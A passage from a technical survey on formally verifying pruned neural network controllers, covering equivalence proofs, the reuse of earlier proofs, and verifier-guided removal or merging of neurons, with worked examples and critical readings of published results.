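For $q = 0.9$ this is about 2.2, so if pruning changes no gap between two scores by more than 2.1, the decision stays the same in every state the threshold covers. This is the margin rule, applied only to states with a large enough margin. VeryDiff's check is more precise because it uses the zonotopes to determine which leads and differences can occur together.

With two outputs, requiring a lead of at least 2.2 selects the same states as requiring a confidence of at least 0.9. With five outputs, the top score can lead each of the others by 2.2 at a confidence of only 0.69. VeryDiff then has to prove more than the definition requires, and may find counterexamples in states below the confidence threshold.

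### The particle-jet classifiers

The main test of confidence-based equivalence comes from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Neural networks could classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, in the collider's first filter. Small networks are well suited to this filter because it runs on custom hardware under strict time limits.

Teuber and colleagues trained four networks with 40 to 160 hidden neurons. They then made 40 pruned networks by removing 10–50% of the neurons and retraining briefly. They tested each one with five sizes of input region and eight confidence thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.9999999. Of the 1,600 queries, VeryDiff proved 77 and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the queries that both proved, VeryDiff was 324.5 times faster in the median.

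These figures are less impressive than they look. The median speed-up is calculated from at most 18 queries. All the tools ran on a single processor thread, but α,β-CROWN can also use graphics processors, and running it on one might narrow the gap. VeryDiff still proved 73 of the queries with difference tracking turned off, so most of its lead over α,β-CROWN does not come from difference tracking.

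Tracking did help with the more useful guarantees. The seven proofs that only tracking found were for thresholds between 0.9 and 0.9999, while the three that only the simpler version found were all for 0.9999999, which covers few states. In one case, tracking proved equivalence at a threshold of 0.9 in five minutes, while the simpler version ran for ten minutes and covered 19% of the region.

Of the 1,600 queries, 1,427 had genuine counterexamples, inputs on which the original network's confidence was at or above the threshold but the pruned network chose another class. This is partly because pruning ruined 17 of the 40 networks, whose accuracy fell from about 75% to below 57%. But those networks account for only 680 queries. Even if all 680 had counterexamples, at least 747 of the 920 queries on the other 23 networks did too, and those networks were all at least 73.9% accurate. A pruned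 network can therefore keep almost all of its accuracy and still contradict a confident decision of the original somewhere in the region.

That "somewhere" may be an input that never occurs in practice. The largest regions extend three standard deviations from the average in each of 16 inputs and include many combinations that real collisions would never produce. The same problem arises for a controller if the region is just a box around its usual states, so it's worth working out which states the system can reach.

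### Which equivalence preserves which safety property

ε equivalence preserves an open-loop property if the original's margin is large enough. A property that compares scores needs a proof that every score involved stays within ε. The programs for ReluDiff and NeuroDiff check only one chosen score, usually that of the original's decision. Another action's score could rise by any amount without violating that check, so it doesn't guarantee the same decision. For a closed-loop property, ε is the deviation $D$ in the budget calculation, and the system must be able to tolerate errors of that size.

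If the pruned controller chooses the same action as the original in every state that the original can reach, then the two controllers, starting in the same state, produce identical runs. The proof is by induction. If both are in the same state after $t$ steps, they take the same action and arrive in the same next state, which is again one that the original can reach. If transitions are random, each next state has the same probability under both controllers.

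Every closed-loop property of the original therefore holds for the pruned controller, whether it concerns collisions, deadlines or the probability of failure. The proof needs no margin and no bound on how errors grow, and the pruned network can behave differently in states that the original never reaches. An engineer who can't compute the reachable states exactly can use any set that provably contains them, such as an inductive invariant.

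Proving that the two networks choose the same actions doesn't require a verifier if the system has finitely many states. The taxi policy reaches only 252 states, so a program can run both networks on each one and compare the actions. If the actions match in all 252 states, every probability Storm calculated for the original is still correct, and the prune-and-check loop can skip model checking for that round. If some differ, the pruned policy may still be safe, but Storm has to check it.

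In a continuous system, the reachable states usually include borders between actions, where Top-1 equivalence fails. Rounding the state to a grid before passing it to the network, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu, avoids this problem because a program can then compare the two networks cell by cell. The safety proof must also be for the system with rounding.

The induction depends on several details:

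- The controller must always take the top-scoring action. If it draws actions at random from the softmax probabilities, two networks with the same top action can still behave differently.
- The model must include every disturbance. If a gust of wind that isn't in the model pushes a drone into a state that the original never reaches, the proof no longer covers the pruned controller.
- Both controllers must resolve ties in the same way. VeryDiff's formal condition requires only that the original's top action be among the top actions of the pruned network. A network pruned until all its scores are zero satisfies this for any original, because every action ties for first place. A proof for a controller should require a strict lead or check the action it actually takes.
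- Rounding errors can reverse a very small lead. Teuber and colleagues note that none of the available equivalence tools fully accounts for floating-point arithmetic.

### What a confidence threshold leaves out

Confidence-based equivalence preserves an open-loop property only in states where the original's confidence reaches the threshold. It usually can't preserve a closed-loop property, because the induction fails at the first state where the original's confidence is below the threshold. In that state, the pruned controller may take a different action, which may lead to states that the original never visits.

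The states it leaves out may be the most dangerous ones. For example, when a drone has an obstacle straight ahead, turning left and turning right may be equally good, while flying straight on means a crash. If both turns score 5.5 and flying straight scores 0, the softmax probabilities are about 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002. The original network favours turning, but neither turn reaches 0.5, so no permitted threshold covers this state. The pruned network could fly straight into the obstacle without violating the equivalence. Here it would be better to verify directly that the pruned network never chooses "straight" when an obstacle is close.

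For controllers, confidence also depends on the arbitrary scale of the rewards. Many reinforcement learning policies score each action by its expected total reward. With two actions, a lead of 0.22 in this score corresponds to a confidence of about 0.55. Multiplying all rewards by ten would raise the lead to 2.2 and the confidence to 0.90 without changing any decision. It therefore makes more sense to state the required lead in units of reward.

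The guarantee depends on the original network's confidence, which the device can't compute without running the large network that pruning was meant to replace. Proving instead that the original takes the same action wherever the pruned network's confidence reaches the threshold would fix this. The device could then check the pruned network's confidence at every step and switch to a cautious fallback whenever it is below the threshold. The fallback needs its own safety proof, because it can take the system to states the original never reaches.

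### Weaker guarantees and noisy inputs

*SimCert* (2026) certifies with a stated probability, rather than with certainty, that a compressed network behaves like the original. This could help where an exact proof takes too long or where the networks are known to disagree in a few places. For a controller, though, such a probability is of little use unless it refers to the states the controller will meet in use. Even then, rare dangerous states may hardly affect it.

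Other methods compare two runs of one network on slightly different inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the difference between corresponding neurons in the two runs, layer by layer. Athavale and colleagues adapt VeryDiff's zonotopes to prove that small input errors can't turn one high-confidence decision into another anywhere in the input space. Their tool, TwoSafe, handles networks with six layers of 50 neurons, while the previous best method handled only about 15 neurons in total.

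The difficult part is to describe two inputs that can lie anywhere in the region but must stay close together. For inputs between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1, they write

$$x = 0.5 + 0.45e_1 + 0.05e_2, \qquad y = 0.5 + 0.45e_1 + 0.05e_3.$$

The shared symbol $e_1$ moves both inputs by the same amount, so their difference is $0.05e_2 - 0.05e_3$, which is never more than 0.1.

This could also help with pruned controllers that have imprecise sensors. Athavale and colleagues compare a network only with itself, but the formula for $W_1\Delta + (W_1 - W_2)y$ also works when the weights differ and $\Delta$ starts at the sensor error instead of zero. The result would bound the gap between the original's output in the true state and the pruned network's output on the faulty reading. If that gap is smaller than the original's margin, this single calculation proves that the open-loop property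 survives both pruning and sensor error.

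## Reusing the original network's proof

A pruned controller that sometimes chooses a different action from the original can still be safe, but an equivalence proof can't show this, so the pruned network itself has to be verified. The verifier can start from the original network's proof, which records how the problem was divided into cases, because the same division often works after pruning.

### A proof as a tree of cases

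To prove a property, a verifier for ReLU networks assumes that some input in the region violates it and tries to derive a contradiction. If approximate bounds aren't enough, it picks a neuron and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. Each case adds a condition, which usually tightens the bounds. The splits form a tree, and the verifier keeps splitting until it finds a counterexample or every leaf (a case with no further splits) is contradictory, which completes the proof.

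Take a policy with two inputs, $x$ between −1 and 1 and $u$ between 1 and 2, and four hidden neurons:

$$A = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad B = \text{ReLU}(-x), \quad C = \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \quad D = \text{ReLU}(u),$$

$$y = 0.9 - A - 0.7B + 0.4C + 0.2D.$$

The property is that $y$ is above 0 everywhere in the region. $D$ is always on and at least 1. Suppose the verifier uses a neuron's exact formula when the neuron's state is known, and the neuron's full range otherwise. Without splits, its lower bound on $y$ is $0.9 - 1 - 0.7 + 0.2 = -0.6$, so it hasn't proved the property yet.

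The verifier splits on $C$ first. If $C$ is on, $x$ is at least 0.5, so $A$ is on and $B$ is off. Then $y$ is at least $0.9 - 0.6x$, which is never below 0.3, so this case is proved. If $C$ is off, the lower bound on $y$ is −0.1, so the verifier also splits on $A$. With $A$ on, $x$ lies between 0 and 0.5 and $y$ is at least 0.6. With $A$ off, $x$ is negative and $y$ is at least 0.4. The proof therefore has three leaves: "$C$ on", "$C$ off and $A$ on", and "$C$ off and $A$ off".

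### Minimal unsatisfiable cores

One of the conditions in the second leaf is unnecessary, because "$A$ on" is enough for a contradiction. If $A$ is on, $B$ must be off, and $y$ is at least $0.9 - 1 + 0.2 = 0.1$ whatever value $C$ takes in its range.

An unsatisfiable core is a set of conditions that can't all be true together. It is minimal if dropping any one of them removes the contradiction. The minimal cores here are "$C$ on", "$A$ on" and "$A$ off", taking the input region, the network's equations and the assumed violation as given. These cores are minimal only for the verifier's approximate bounds. With exact reasoning, assuming that a true property is violated leads to a contradiction without any conditions on neurons.

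Small cores are useful because they rule out more combinations. For example, the core "$A$ on" excludes every combination in which $A$ is on. MUC-G4, Li and Li's method for compressed networks, extracts a core each time it closes a leaf and skips any later branch that contains that core.

### Testing the old cores on the pruned network

Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weight in the example, the 0.2. The original's margin is 0.3 and the deletion moves the output by up to 0.4, so the margin rule gives no guarantee. Testing the old cores gives these lower bounds on $y$:

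| Neuron states | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ on | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| $A$ on | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| $A$ off | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| $A$ on and $C$ off | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The core "$A$ on" fails, but the property may still hold, because the bound may be too loose. The verifier now has to search only the cases with $A$ on, which it splits on $C$. If $C$ is on, the surviving core "$C$ on" rules the case out. If $C$ is off, the bound is 0.4, which rules that case out too. The pruned policy therefore has the property, and the verifier computed four bounds instead of the five it would need from scratch.

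The original leaf "$C$ off and $A$ on" would have survived the pruning, but the smaller core taken from it did not. A smaller core rules out more combinations, but its bound is closer to zero, so pruning breaks it more easily.

MUC-G4 does the same on a larger scale:

1. Verify the original network and save the core of every closed leaf, along with any branches that the verifier didn't finish.
2. Write down the compressed network's equations using the same neurons, with a weight of zero for each deleted connection.
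3. Check the unfinished branches with the new weights.
4. Check each core with the new weights. If it is still contradictory, it rules out every combination of neuron states that contains it.
5. If a core fails, search the branches that contain it, and stop if a counterexample turns up.
6. If no branch is left, the property holds for the compressed network.

If the original network already violated the property, MUC-G4 starts its search near the old counterexample.

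The procedure is sound because the leaves of the original tree cover every combination of on and off states, and each finished leaf contains a core. Neither fact depends on the weights, so pruning can't change them. The contradictions do depend on the weights, so the verifier has to check each one again.

Skipping that check can produce a false proof, so the old proof reduces the work of finding a new one but can't replace it. Suppose pruning also deletes the 0.4, which leaves $y = 0.9 - A - 0.7B$. At $x = 1$ the output is −0.1, so the property is now false. A verifier that reused the old core "$A$ on" without checking it would ignore every positive $x$ and report that the policy is safe.

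The verifier also has to recompute the approximations inside each check. For a neuron whose input $x$ may lie anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, MUC-G4 replaces the ReLU with three linear conditions on its output $\hat x$:

$$\hat x \ge 0, \qquad \hat x \ge x, \qquad \hat x \le \frac{u}{u-l}(x - l).$$

The linear constraints for a ReLU describe a triangle that contains its graph between the input bounds $l$ and $u$. Deleting a weight that used to cancel another can widen the neuron's input range. The old triangle would then leave out values the neuron can take, so a contradiction based on it would not prove that the pruned network is safe.

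### How many cores survived

Li and Li tested MUC-G4 on the 45 ACAS Xu networks after rounding their weights, using two of the standard safety properties. For each problem, they measured the original proof's validity, which they defined as the share of its cores that were still contradictory in the compressed network.

Validity was 100% in 17.4% of the results, between 95% and just under 100% in 76.8%, and between 90% and 95% in the other 5.8%. These must be percentages of proofs, not of cores as the text states, because a single core either survives or doesn't. They match 12, 53 and 4 proofs out of 69, so only 12 proofs carried over completely. In the other 57, at least one core failed and MUC-G4 had to search again, but only in the branches that contained a failed core.

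The pruning test used eight small classifiers of handwritten digits, with 20 to 200 hidden neurons, and deleted 20% of their connections. The property was that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 never alters the answer, and Li and Li checked it for four images. Far fewer cores survived:

| Share of cores still valid | Share of proofs |
|---|---|
| 80–100% | 47.2% |
| 60–80% | 11.1% |
| 40–60% | 13.9% |
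| 20–40% | 11.1% |
| 0–20% | 16.7% |

These figures fit 36 proofs, but eight networks and four images give only 32 problems. Whatever the exact count, about one proof in six was nearly useless after pruning.

Li and Li conclude that pruning disturbs the neurons' states more than rounding does. This is plausible, since rounding changes each weight slightly and pruning removes some entirely. But the pruning and rounding tests also used different networks and properties, so a fair comparison would require running both tests on the same ones.

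### How much time the cores saved

On average, MUC-G4 was 14.1 times as fast as verification from scratch on the rounded networks and 9.2 times as fast on the pruned ones. It also solved some problems that verification from scratch couldn't finish in time. However, it was much slower on three problems for the pruned networks, because following the old proof led the search in unhelpful directions. For the rounded networks, the property was false in most of the problems without a speed-up, and the slowdown on those was small.

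An average speed-up can hide a lot of variation. If nine problems take as long as before and the tenth finishes 100 times as fast, the average speed-up is 10.9. The averages also leave out problems that neither method finished.

Li and Li compared MUC-G4 with a plain version of their own solver, not with a leading verifier, so that only the reuse of cores would differ. This is a fair way to measure reuse, but they admit that overall performance "may not be satisfactory". A faster verifier that starts from scratch could well beat MUC-G4. They suggest combining MUC-G4 with an existing verifier, which would handle the individual cases.

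### Reusing the tree of splits

An earlier tool, IVAN, keeps the whole tree instead of the cores. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, which introduced IVAN, gives an example proof with five leaves. Verifying from scratch requires computing bounds for nine cases: the original problem, three intermediate cases and the five leaves. For a modified network, IVAN starts from the leaves, so at first it computes bounds for only those five. It then splits any leaf that is no longer contradictory.

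A tree with $n$ leaves has $2n - 1$ cases, so going straight to the leaves saves at most about half the bound computations. To save more, IVAN removes splits that barely improved the bounds the first time, which reduces the example to three leaves. When it needs new splits, it gives priority to neurons that worked well in the original proof. In the most successful test, it cut a tree from 345 cases to 28 and finished 43 times as fast.

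Like MUC-G4, IVAN is sound because its leaves cover all cases and it checks each one with the new weights. It is also complete, since it can keep splitting until it has an answer.

IVAN was tested on networks with rounded weights but not on pruned ones. On ACAS Xu, it was 9.5 times as fast as verification from scratch when the weights were rounded to 16 bits and 3.1 times as fast when they were rounded to 8. Reuse saved less time when the weights changed more. In another test, the researchers changed every weight at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was faster than verification from scratch on all five image classifiers, but with changes of 10% it was slower on four of them.

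IVAN needs both networks to have the same layout, but deleted connections and neurons can stay in the layout with weights of zero. IVAN could therefore verify a pruned network, and Li and Li's claim that earlier methods such as IVAN can't handle pruning's structural changes seems too strong. IVAN may not be faster than verifying the pruned network from scratch, because deleting a weight changes it by 100%, though many other weights may stay the same.

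For changes to the last layer alone, a theorem shows when the old tree is certain to work. Let $E$ be the matrix of changes, $m$ the lowest bound on the margin at any leaf, and $\eta$ the greatest length of the vector that enters the last layer. The vector $c$ turns the network's outputs into the margin. For example, if the property compares two scores, $c$ contains a 1 and a −1. The old tree still proves the property if

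$$\|E\|_F \le \frac{m}{\|c\|\,\eta}.$$

This is the margin rule applied to the leaves. If $m$ is 0.5, $\eta$ is 4 and the property compares two scores, the right-hand side is about 0.088, so an engineer could delete 78 last-layer weights of 0.01 without rechecking any leaf. The theorem doesn't apply if earlier layers change too.

### Reusing safe regions inside the network

A proof template is a region of values at a middle layer from which the rest of the network always produces a safe output. If the verifier can show that every input in a new problem produces values in that region, it doesn't have to analyse the remaining layers. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) introduces FANC, a tool that transfers templates from one network to its compressed versions.

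FANC creates the templates by letting part of an image vary as much as possible while the verifier can still prove the network safe, and recording the range of each neuron at the chosen layer. For a compressed network, it runs the same image through the new weights and enlarges each template to include values around the result. The method is sound because it then checks that the rest of the compressed network is safe for the whole template, and discards any template that fails. If a problem doesn't fit into any template, FANC continues with the ordinary verifier, so it proves at least as much as that verifier would.

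The tests on pruned networks asked whether arbitrary changes to a two-by-two patch of pixels could alter the answer. A digit image has 729 such patches, so each image gives 729 closely related problems. For a network with seven layers of 200 neurons, the average times per image were:

| Weights removed | From scratch | With templates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.7 s | 11.3 s |
| 40% | 30.1 s | 10.8 s |
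| 60% | 29.5 s | 10.6 s |
| 70% | 28.6 s | 26.3 s |
| 80% | 28.3 s | 29.1 s |

Reuse worked well up to 60% sparsity and then stopped working almost at once. Across all the pruned networks, the median speed-up was 1.48.

Most of this gain comes from sharing templates among the 729 problems, not from carrying a proof to another network. The first row shows that FANC was already 2.8 times as fast on the unpruned network. Transferring the templates saves about 11 seconds per pruned version, the time it takes to create them. With new templates for every version, the total would be about 22 seconds, still less than starting from scratch.

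The method helps more when more problems share a template. A controller with one safety property over one region may have no second problem that could use the same template. A closed-loop proof that divides the states into many boxes, such as the 252 rectangles in the Mountain Car check, is a better candidate.

### When templates slow the verifier down

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied when templates are worth using, though only for many problems on the same network. If a network has $L$ similar layers, the templates sit at layer $k$, and a share $\rho$ of the problems fit into them, the time saved is

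$$\rho\,\frac{L-k}{L}$$

of the total, minus the time needed to create and compare templates. With seven layers, templates at the second and 80% of the problems fitting, the saving is 57%, which makes verification at most 2.3 times as fast. If only 10% fit, the saving is 7%, and the overhead can easily exceed it.

In their tests, a fixed choice of templates ranged from 14% slower to 1.91 times as fast as using no templates. Their own tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample problems, then chooses the layers and templates based on the results, using no templates if they wouldn't save time. It was 1.13 times as fast on average as the fixed choice. Where templates didn't help, FastCert was 1.6% slower on average than using none, while the fixed choice was 10.1% slower.

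This is because a template that covers several problems must allow for every neuron that is unstable in any of them. If ten problems have five unstable neurons each, a shared template has only five when the neurons are the same in every problem, but fifty when they are all different. With fifty, the bounds for the remaining layers will probably be too loose to prove anything.

Templates covered many more problems on networks trained to be provably robust than on networks without that training, and they covered none on one ordinary photograph classifier. Most reinforcement learning policies aren't trained for provable robustness, so an engineer should try templates on a sample before relying on them.

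### Conflicts that hold for only one network

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) saves contradictory combinations of neuron states, much as MUC-G4 does, but reuses them without rechecking. This is sound because the network stays the same and each new problem narrows the input region or the definition of a violation. If no input in a large region can both turn $A$ on and violate the property, no input in part of that region can either.

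They tested this on a controller trained by reinforcement learning to dock a spacecraft. A second network learned a Lyapunov function, a measure that falls as the spacecraft approaches its goal, which can show that the controller reaches its target and avoids unsafe states. A verifier then checked the function. Whenever the verifier ran out of time, the program split the region in half and passed the saved conflicts on to both halves. Over 491 problems, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. In another test, which looked for the largest change to an image that leaves the network's answer the same, verification was 1.35 times as fast.

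These conflicts are only valid for an unchanged network, and pruning changes it, so they can't be reused without checking them. The false proof in the example above came from skipping that check. Conflicts can still speed up verification of the pruned network. If its safety property covers a large region, the verifier can collect new conflicts for the pruned weights and reuse them each time it splits that region.

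### Using an old proof while pruning

An engineer who prunes a controller in rounds could combine these methods. The tree or cores from the last accepted version are probably a better starting point than those from the original, because fewer weights have changed. A poor choice may slow verification but won't make the result wrong, as long as the old cases cover the whole region and the verifier checks each one again.

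The order of the checks can also save time. Running a network on one input takes far less time than verifying it, so any counterexample from an earlier rejected version is worth trying first. The verifier can then start with the cores whose bounds were closest to zero, because they are the most likely to fail. On a few problems, an old proof makes the search much slower, so one can also run a second verifier from scratch in parallel and take whichever answer comes first.

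Li and Li also want to use the original network's proof during compression to produce safer networks, but leave this to future work. The bounds in the example's table suggest how it might work. Deleting the weight of 0.2 lowers every bound by 0.2, which takes the bound for "$A$ on" below zero because it was only 0.1. A pruning algorithm required to keep every bound above zero would have kept that weight and searched for another to remove.

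## Letting a verifier choose which neurons to remove

An engineer can use a verifier to prove that removing part of a network is harmless before removing it. *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Lahav and Katz, 2021) applies this method to whole neurons. The smaller network then agrees with the original over a stated region, either exactly or within a known tolerance, so the original's safety proof can carry over.

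Other researchers instead shrink a network to make verification faster. They verify the small network and deduce from the result that the large one is safe.

### What makes a neuron redundant

Lahav and Katz build on a 2020 method by Gokulanathan and colleagues that looks for dead neurons, which output zero for every input in the region. The verifier searches the region for an input that would switch a neuron on. If it proves that none exists, deleting the neuron doesn't change the network's output for any input in the region. According to Lahav and Katz, the 2020 method made networks up to 10% smaller.

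They add four other kinds of redundant neuron:

- An always-on neuron never receives a negative input. Its ReLU has no effect, so the neuron computes a linear formula that one can fold into the next layer.
- A forward-redundant neuron may switch on and off, but later layers cancel the effect. Replacing it with a linear formula, such as a constant zero, leaves the output unchanged.
- A result-preserving neuron can affect the scores, but replacing it never changes which score is highest.
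- A relaxed-redundant neuron is almost linear, so a linear formula can replace it with an error below a chosen tolerance.

To test whether a neuron is forward-redundant, the verifier analyses two copies of the network from that neuron onwards, one with the neuron replaced, and searches for an input on which their outputs differ. To test whether the neuron is result-preserving, it searches for an input on which the top scores differ. Each test is a small equivalence proof of the kind VeryDiff attempts for whole networks.

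Finding relaxed-redundant neurons takes only a calculation. If a neuron's input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the best straight line differs from the ReLU by at most

$$\frac{-l\,u}{2(u-l)}.$$

This is 0.25 for an input between −1 and 1, but only about 0.005 for one between −0.01 and 1. Neurons that are nearly always on or nearly always off therefore cause little error.

Deleting a dead neuron saves memory, but folding an always-on neuron into the next layer can increase memory use. In a network with 50 neurons per layer, a typical neuron has 50 incoming and 50 outgoing weights. Folding it removes those 100 weights, but can add a direct connection from each of the 50 neurons before it to each of the 50 after it, or 2,500 new weights. Other always-on neurons in the same layer can share these connections, so the network ends up smaller than it was only if more than 25 of them are folded.

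### Few removals over the whole input range

Lahav and Katz tested their method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Over the full range of inputs, very few neurons were redundant:

| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | Proved bound on the output error |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 4.0% | 0 |
| Dead and always-on | 4.2% | 0 |
| Also relaxed-redundant, tolerance 0.0001 | 4.2% | 0.02 |
| Also relaxed-redundant, tolerance 0.001 | 4.6% | 2.64 |
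| Also relaxed-redundant, tolerance 0.01 | 4.9% | 525.1 |

Pruning at the loosest tolerance removes only about two more neurons per network than exact removal, but it raises the error bound from 0 to 525.1. Teuber and colleagues allowed the scores of pruned ACAS Xu networks to change by up to 0.05, and only the tightest tolerance here meets that limit.

Lahav and Katz say that their bounds are far from tight. One avoidable cause is that their derivation counts each removed neuron's own error twice. When a line replaces a ReLU, they add both the line's error and its constant term to the bound, and for the best line these two numbers are equal. Correcting this would at most halve the bound, which would still be above 260.

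### Slicing the input range

Many more neurons are redundant in a smaller region of the input space, because fewer switch between on and off. Lahav and Katz therefore divided the range of each of the five inputs into eight parts, which gives 32,768 boxes, and simplified a separate copy of the network for each box. At run time, the program looks up the box that contains the current state and runs only that box's network.

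For each box, they first used an optimisation solver to bound every neuron's input, with a limit of ten seconds per bound. They then ran the network on 100,000 random inputs to rule out neurons that clearly switch, and gave the remaining candidates to the verifier, with a limit of four hours per query. On 50 boxes drawn at random, this removed an average of 82.5% of the neurons:

| Step | Share of neurons removed |
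|---|---|
| Bounds from the solver | 68.5% |
| Verifier, dead or always-on neurons | 1.7% |
| Verifier, result-preserving neurons | 12.3% |

The verifier found most of the removable neurons with the proofs that took the least computation. It ran out of time on another 7.2% of the neurons. The results also varied between boxes. In some, every neuron was redundant and the network reduced to a single linear formula, while in another only 58% could be removed.

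Lahav and Katz report these time limits but no total running time. At ten seconds per bound, bounding 300 neurons from above and below could take 100 minutes per box. All the boxes of one network could take over six years on a single machine, although many queries probably finish early and the boxes can run in parallel.

Slicing also needs a lot of memory. In the best case, every box needs only a linear formula, which has 30 numbers for five inputs and five outputs. The 32,768 boxes then need about 983,000 numbers, compared with about 13,000 parameters in the original network. At four bytes per number, all 45 sliced networks would take about 177 MB, more than the 120 MB that older aircraft computers can hold. Slicing this finely would therefore produce the kind of large table that the networks replaced. Lahav and Katz recommend slicing only where memory is plentiful and speed matters most.

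### Harmless removals can be harmful together

Proving that each of two neurons is redundant doesn't prove that one can remove both. Suppose a vehicle brakes if $y$ is above 0, where

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - A - B),$$

and the neurons $A$ and $B$ both output values between 1 and 2 whenever an obstacle is close. Then $y$ is 1. Deleting $A$ leaves $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - B)$, which is still 1, and deleting $B$ has the same result. But deleting both leaves $1 - \text{ReLU}(1) = 0$, and the vehicle never brakes for a close obstacle. Each neuron is redundant only because the other one is there.

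Deleting $A$ or $B$ alone does not change the output, so adding up these output errors would give zero, although deleting both causes an error of 1. Lahav and Katz avoid this mistake for relaxed-redundant neurons by bounding how far each replacement moves the neuron's own value, then carrying these errors forward through the weights and adding them up. In the example, each deletion moves the neuron's value by up to 2, so this method bounds the output error by 4, which is valid but much too high.

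For the other kinds, it is safe to remove one neuron at a time and test the next one on the network that remains. After $A$ is removed, $B$ fails the test and stays. If every removal preserves the output exactly, the final network agrees with the original. The same holds for decisions, provided there are no ties. If the test allows a tolerance, each new version needs to be compared with the original, as with the deviation budget.

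In their experiment, Lahav and Katz used a shortcut for result-preserving neurons. They tested each neuron separately, used random inputs to find a large set that seemed safe to remove together, and then ran a single query on the whole set. The query produced a proof in 75% of the boxes, and in those boxes they removed another 24.6% of the neurons. In the other boxes, the separate proofs weren't enough to justify removing the neurons together. The averages don't quite fit together, since an average of 12.3% over all boxes would imply success in half of them, not three quarters. The figures may come from different samples.

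### Merging neurons to verify the original

Verifying a small network can prove a large one safe only if the small network allows for everything the large one can do. Then, if the small network is safe, the large one must be as well. But the large network may be safe even when the small one isn't, because the small one may also allow outputs that the large one never produces.

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, construct such a network by removing neurons that barely vary over the region and adding their possible effects to the next layer as an interval. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a small network whose output should never be negative. Its five hidden neurons have the following ranges:

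| Range over the region | Weight to the output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.09 to 0.11 | −5 | −0.55 to −0.45 |
| 0.18 to 0.22 | −5 | −1.1 to −0.9 |
| 1.4 to 2 | 1 | 1.4 to 2 |

The neurons in the first three rows hardly vary. The reduction removes them and gives the output a bias that may take any value from −0.55 to −0.45. For every input in the region, the reduced network's possible outputs then include the original network's output. Adding up the contributions gives an output range from −0.25 to 0.65. This range is inconclusive, so the verifier would have to analyse the two remaining neurons more precisely or put some of the removed ones back.

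Replacing a neuron with a constant bias is also better than setting its output to zero. Zeroing the neuron in the third row would move the output by up to 0.55, while replacing it with a constant bias of −0.5 moves the output by at most 0.05.

A successful proof also covers a small network that one could deploy. If the reduced network is safe for every bias in the interval, it is safe with the bias fixed at any value in that interval, such as −0.5. Fixing the bias gives an ordinary network with two hidden neurons, and the same proof shows that both this network and the original are safe. But the proof holds only in the region for which the verifier computed the ranges. Outside that region, the removed neurons might vary a lot, and the small network might behave quite differently from the original.

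### How much merging reduces the work

Ladner and Althoff group neurons whose ranges all lie within a tolerance $\delta$ of a common value. The program uses bisection to find a $\delta$ that gives the chosen network size. It starts with a very small network and enlarges it if the proof fails, up to the original if necessary. It reduces each layer just before analysing it, so it analyses the full network only if the smaller versions fail. The method also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which Lahav and Katz's method isn't designed for.

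After pruning, three classifiers of handwritten digits had only 5–15% of their neurons left, and the verifier could still prove for every test image that changing each pixel by up to 0.01 would not change the answer. Removing too many neurons can make verification fail. For a sigmoid classifier with six layers of 200 neurons, the verifier succeeded on every image it could verify with the full network when 42% of the neurons remained, but on only 69% of those images when 24% remained.

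The gain on ACAS Xu was smaller. For one property, 61% of the neurons remained, and the average verification time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, including the time for the reduction. The digit tests cover small regions around single images, where many neurons are nearly constant, while the ACAS Xu properties cover much wider ranges of inputs. Ladner and Althoff also cite a different method that can reduce an ACAS Xu network to ten neurons, but the resulting output ranges had a radius of up to $10^{17}$, far too wide to prove anything.

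A reduced network remains valid for any region inside the one used to build it, so a verifier that splits a region can use the same reduced network for all the parts. Ladner and Althoff also reused a reduced network in a closed-loop proof for a quadrotor that climbs to a set height and hovers. They took the states the drone could reach after four seconds, enlarged this set by a factor of 1.5 and built a reduced controller for it. The verifier could use this controller for 60% of the remaining control steps and switched back to the original whenever the reachable states left the enlarged set. The resulting ranges were only slightly wider than when the verifier used the original controller throughout.

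### Checking the reduction itself

A bug in the program that merges the neurons could invalidate the argument, even if the verifier works correctly. Elboher and colleagues therefore propose a proof in two parts that an independent program can check. One part shows that the reduced network allows every output of the original, and the other shows that the reduced network is safe. Together they imply that the original is safe.

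The first part has one step per layer. The checker confirms that the remaining weights match those in the original network and that the new bias interval equals the removed neurons' ranges multiplied by their outgoing weights. This is simple enough for a small program using exact arithmetic. The verifier Marabou can already produce the second part. Its proofs grow with the number of case splits, so a smaller network should have a shorter proof.

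If the verifier finds a counterexample in the reduced network, the program runs the original network on the same input. If the original is also unsafe on that input, the property is false. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the program restores some detail to the reduced network and tries again. It produces the two proofs only after a reduced network passes verification.

Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and haven't yet implemented or evaluated it. Their own example shows why the first part is necessary. They give the output range as −0.05 to 0.45 instead of −0.25 to 0.65, and use this wrong range as the bias interval in both of their ways of passing the reduced network to Marabou. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the original network outputs 0.2, but with this bias the reduced network outputs at least 0.6. The reduced network no longer covers the original, and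 interval arithmetic would "prove" that the output is never below 0.25. A checker that recomputed the bias interval as −0.55 to −0.45 would reject the reduction.

### Transferring a result through the margin

An ordinary pruned network has no intervals to account for what was lost, but the margin rule still proves the original safe if the pruned network's margin exceeds twice the output deviation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Quantum Optimization*, another version of the work on Ising solvers, also give a formula for a valid bound $\tau$ on the deviation:

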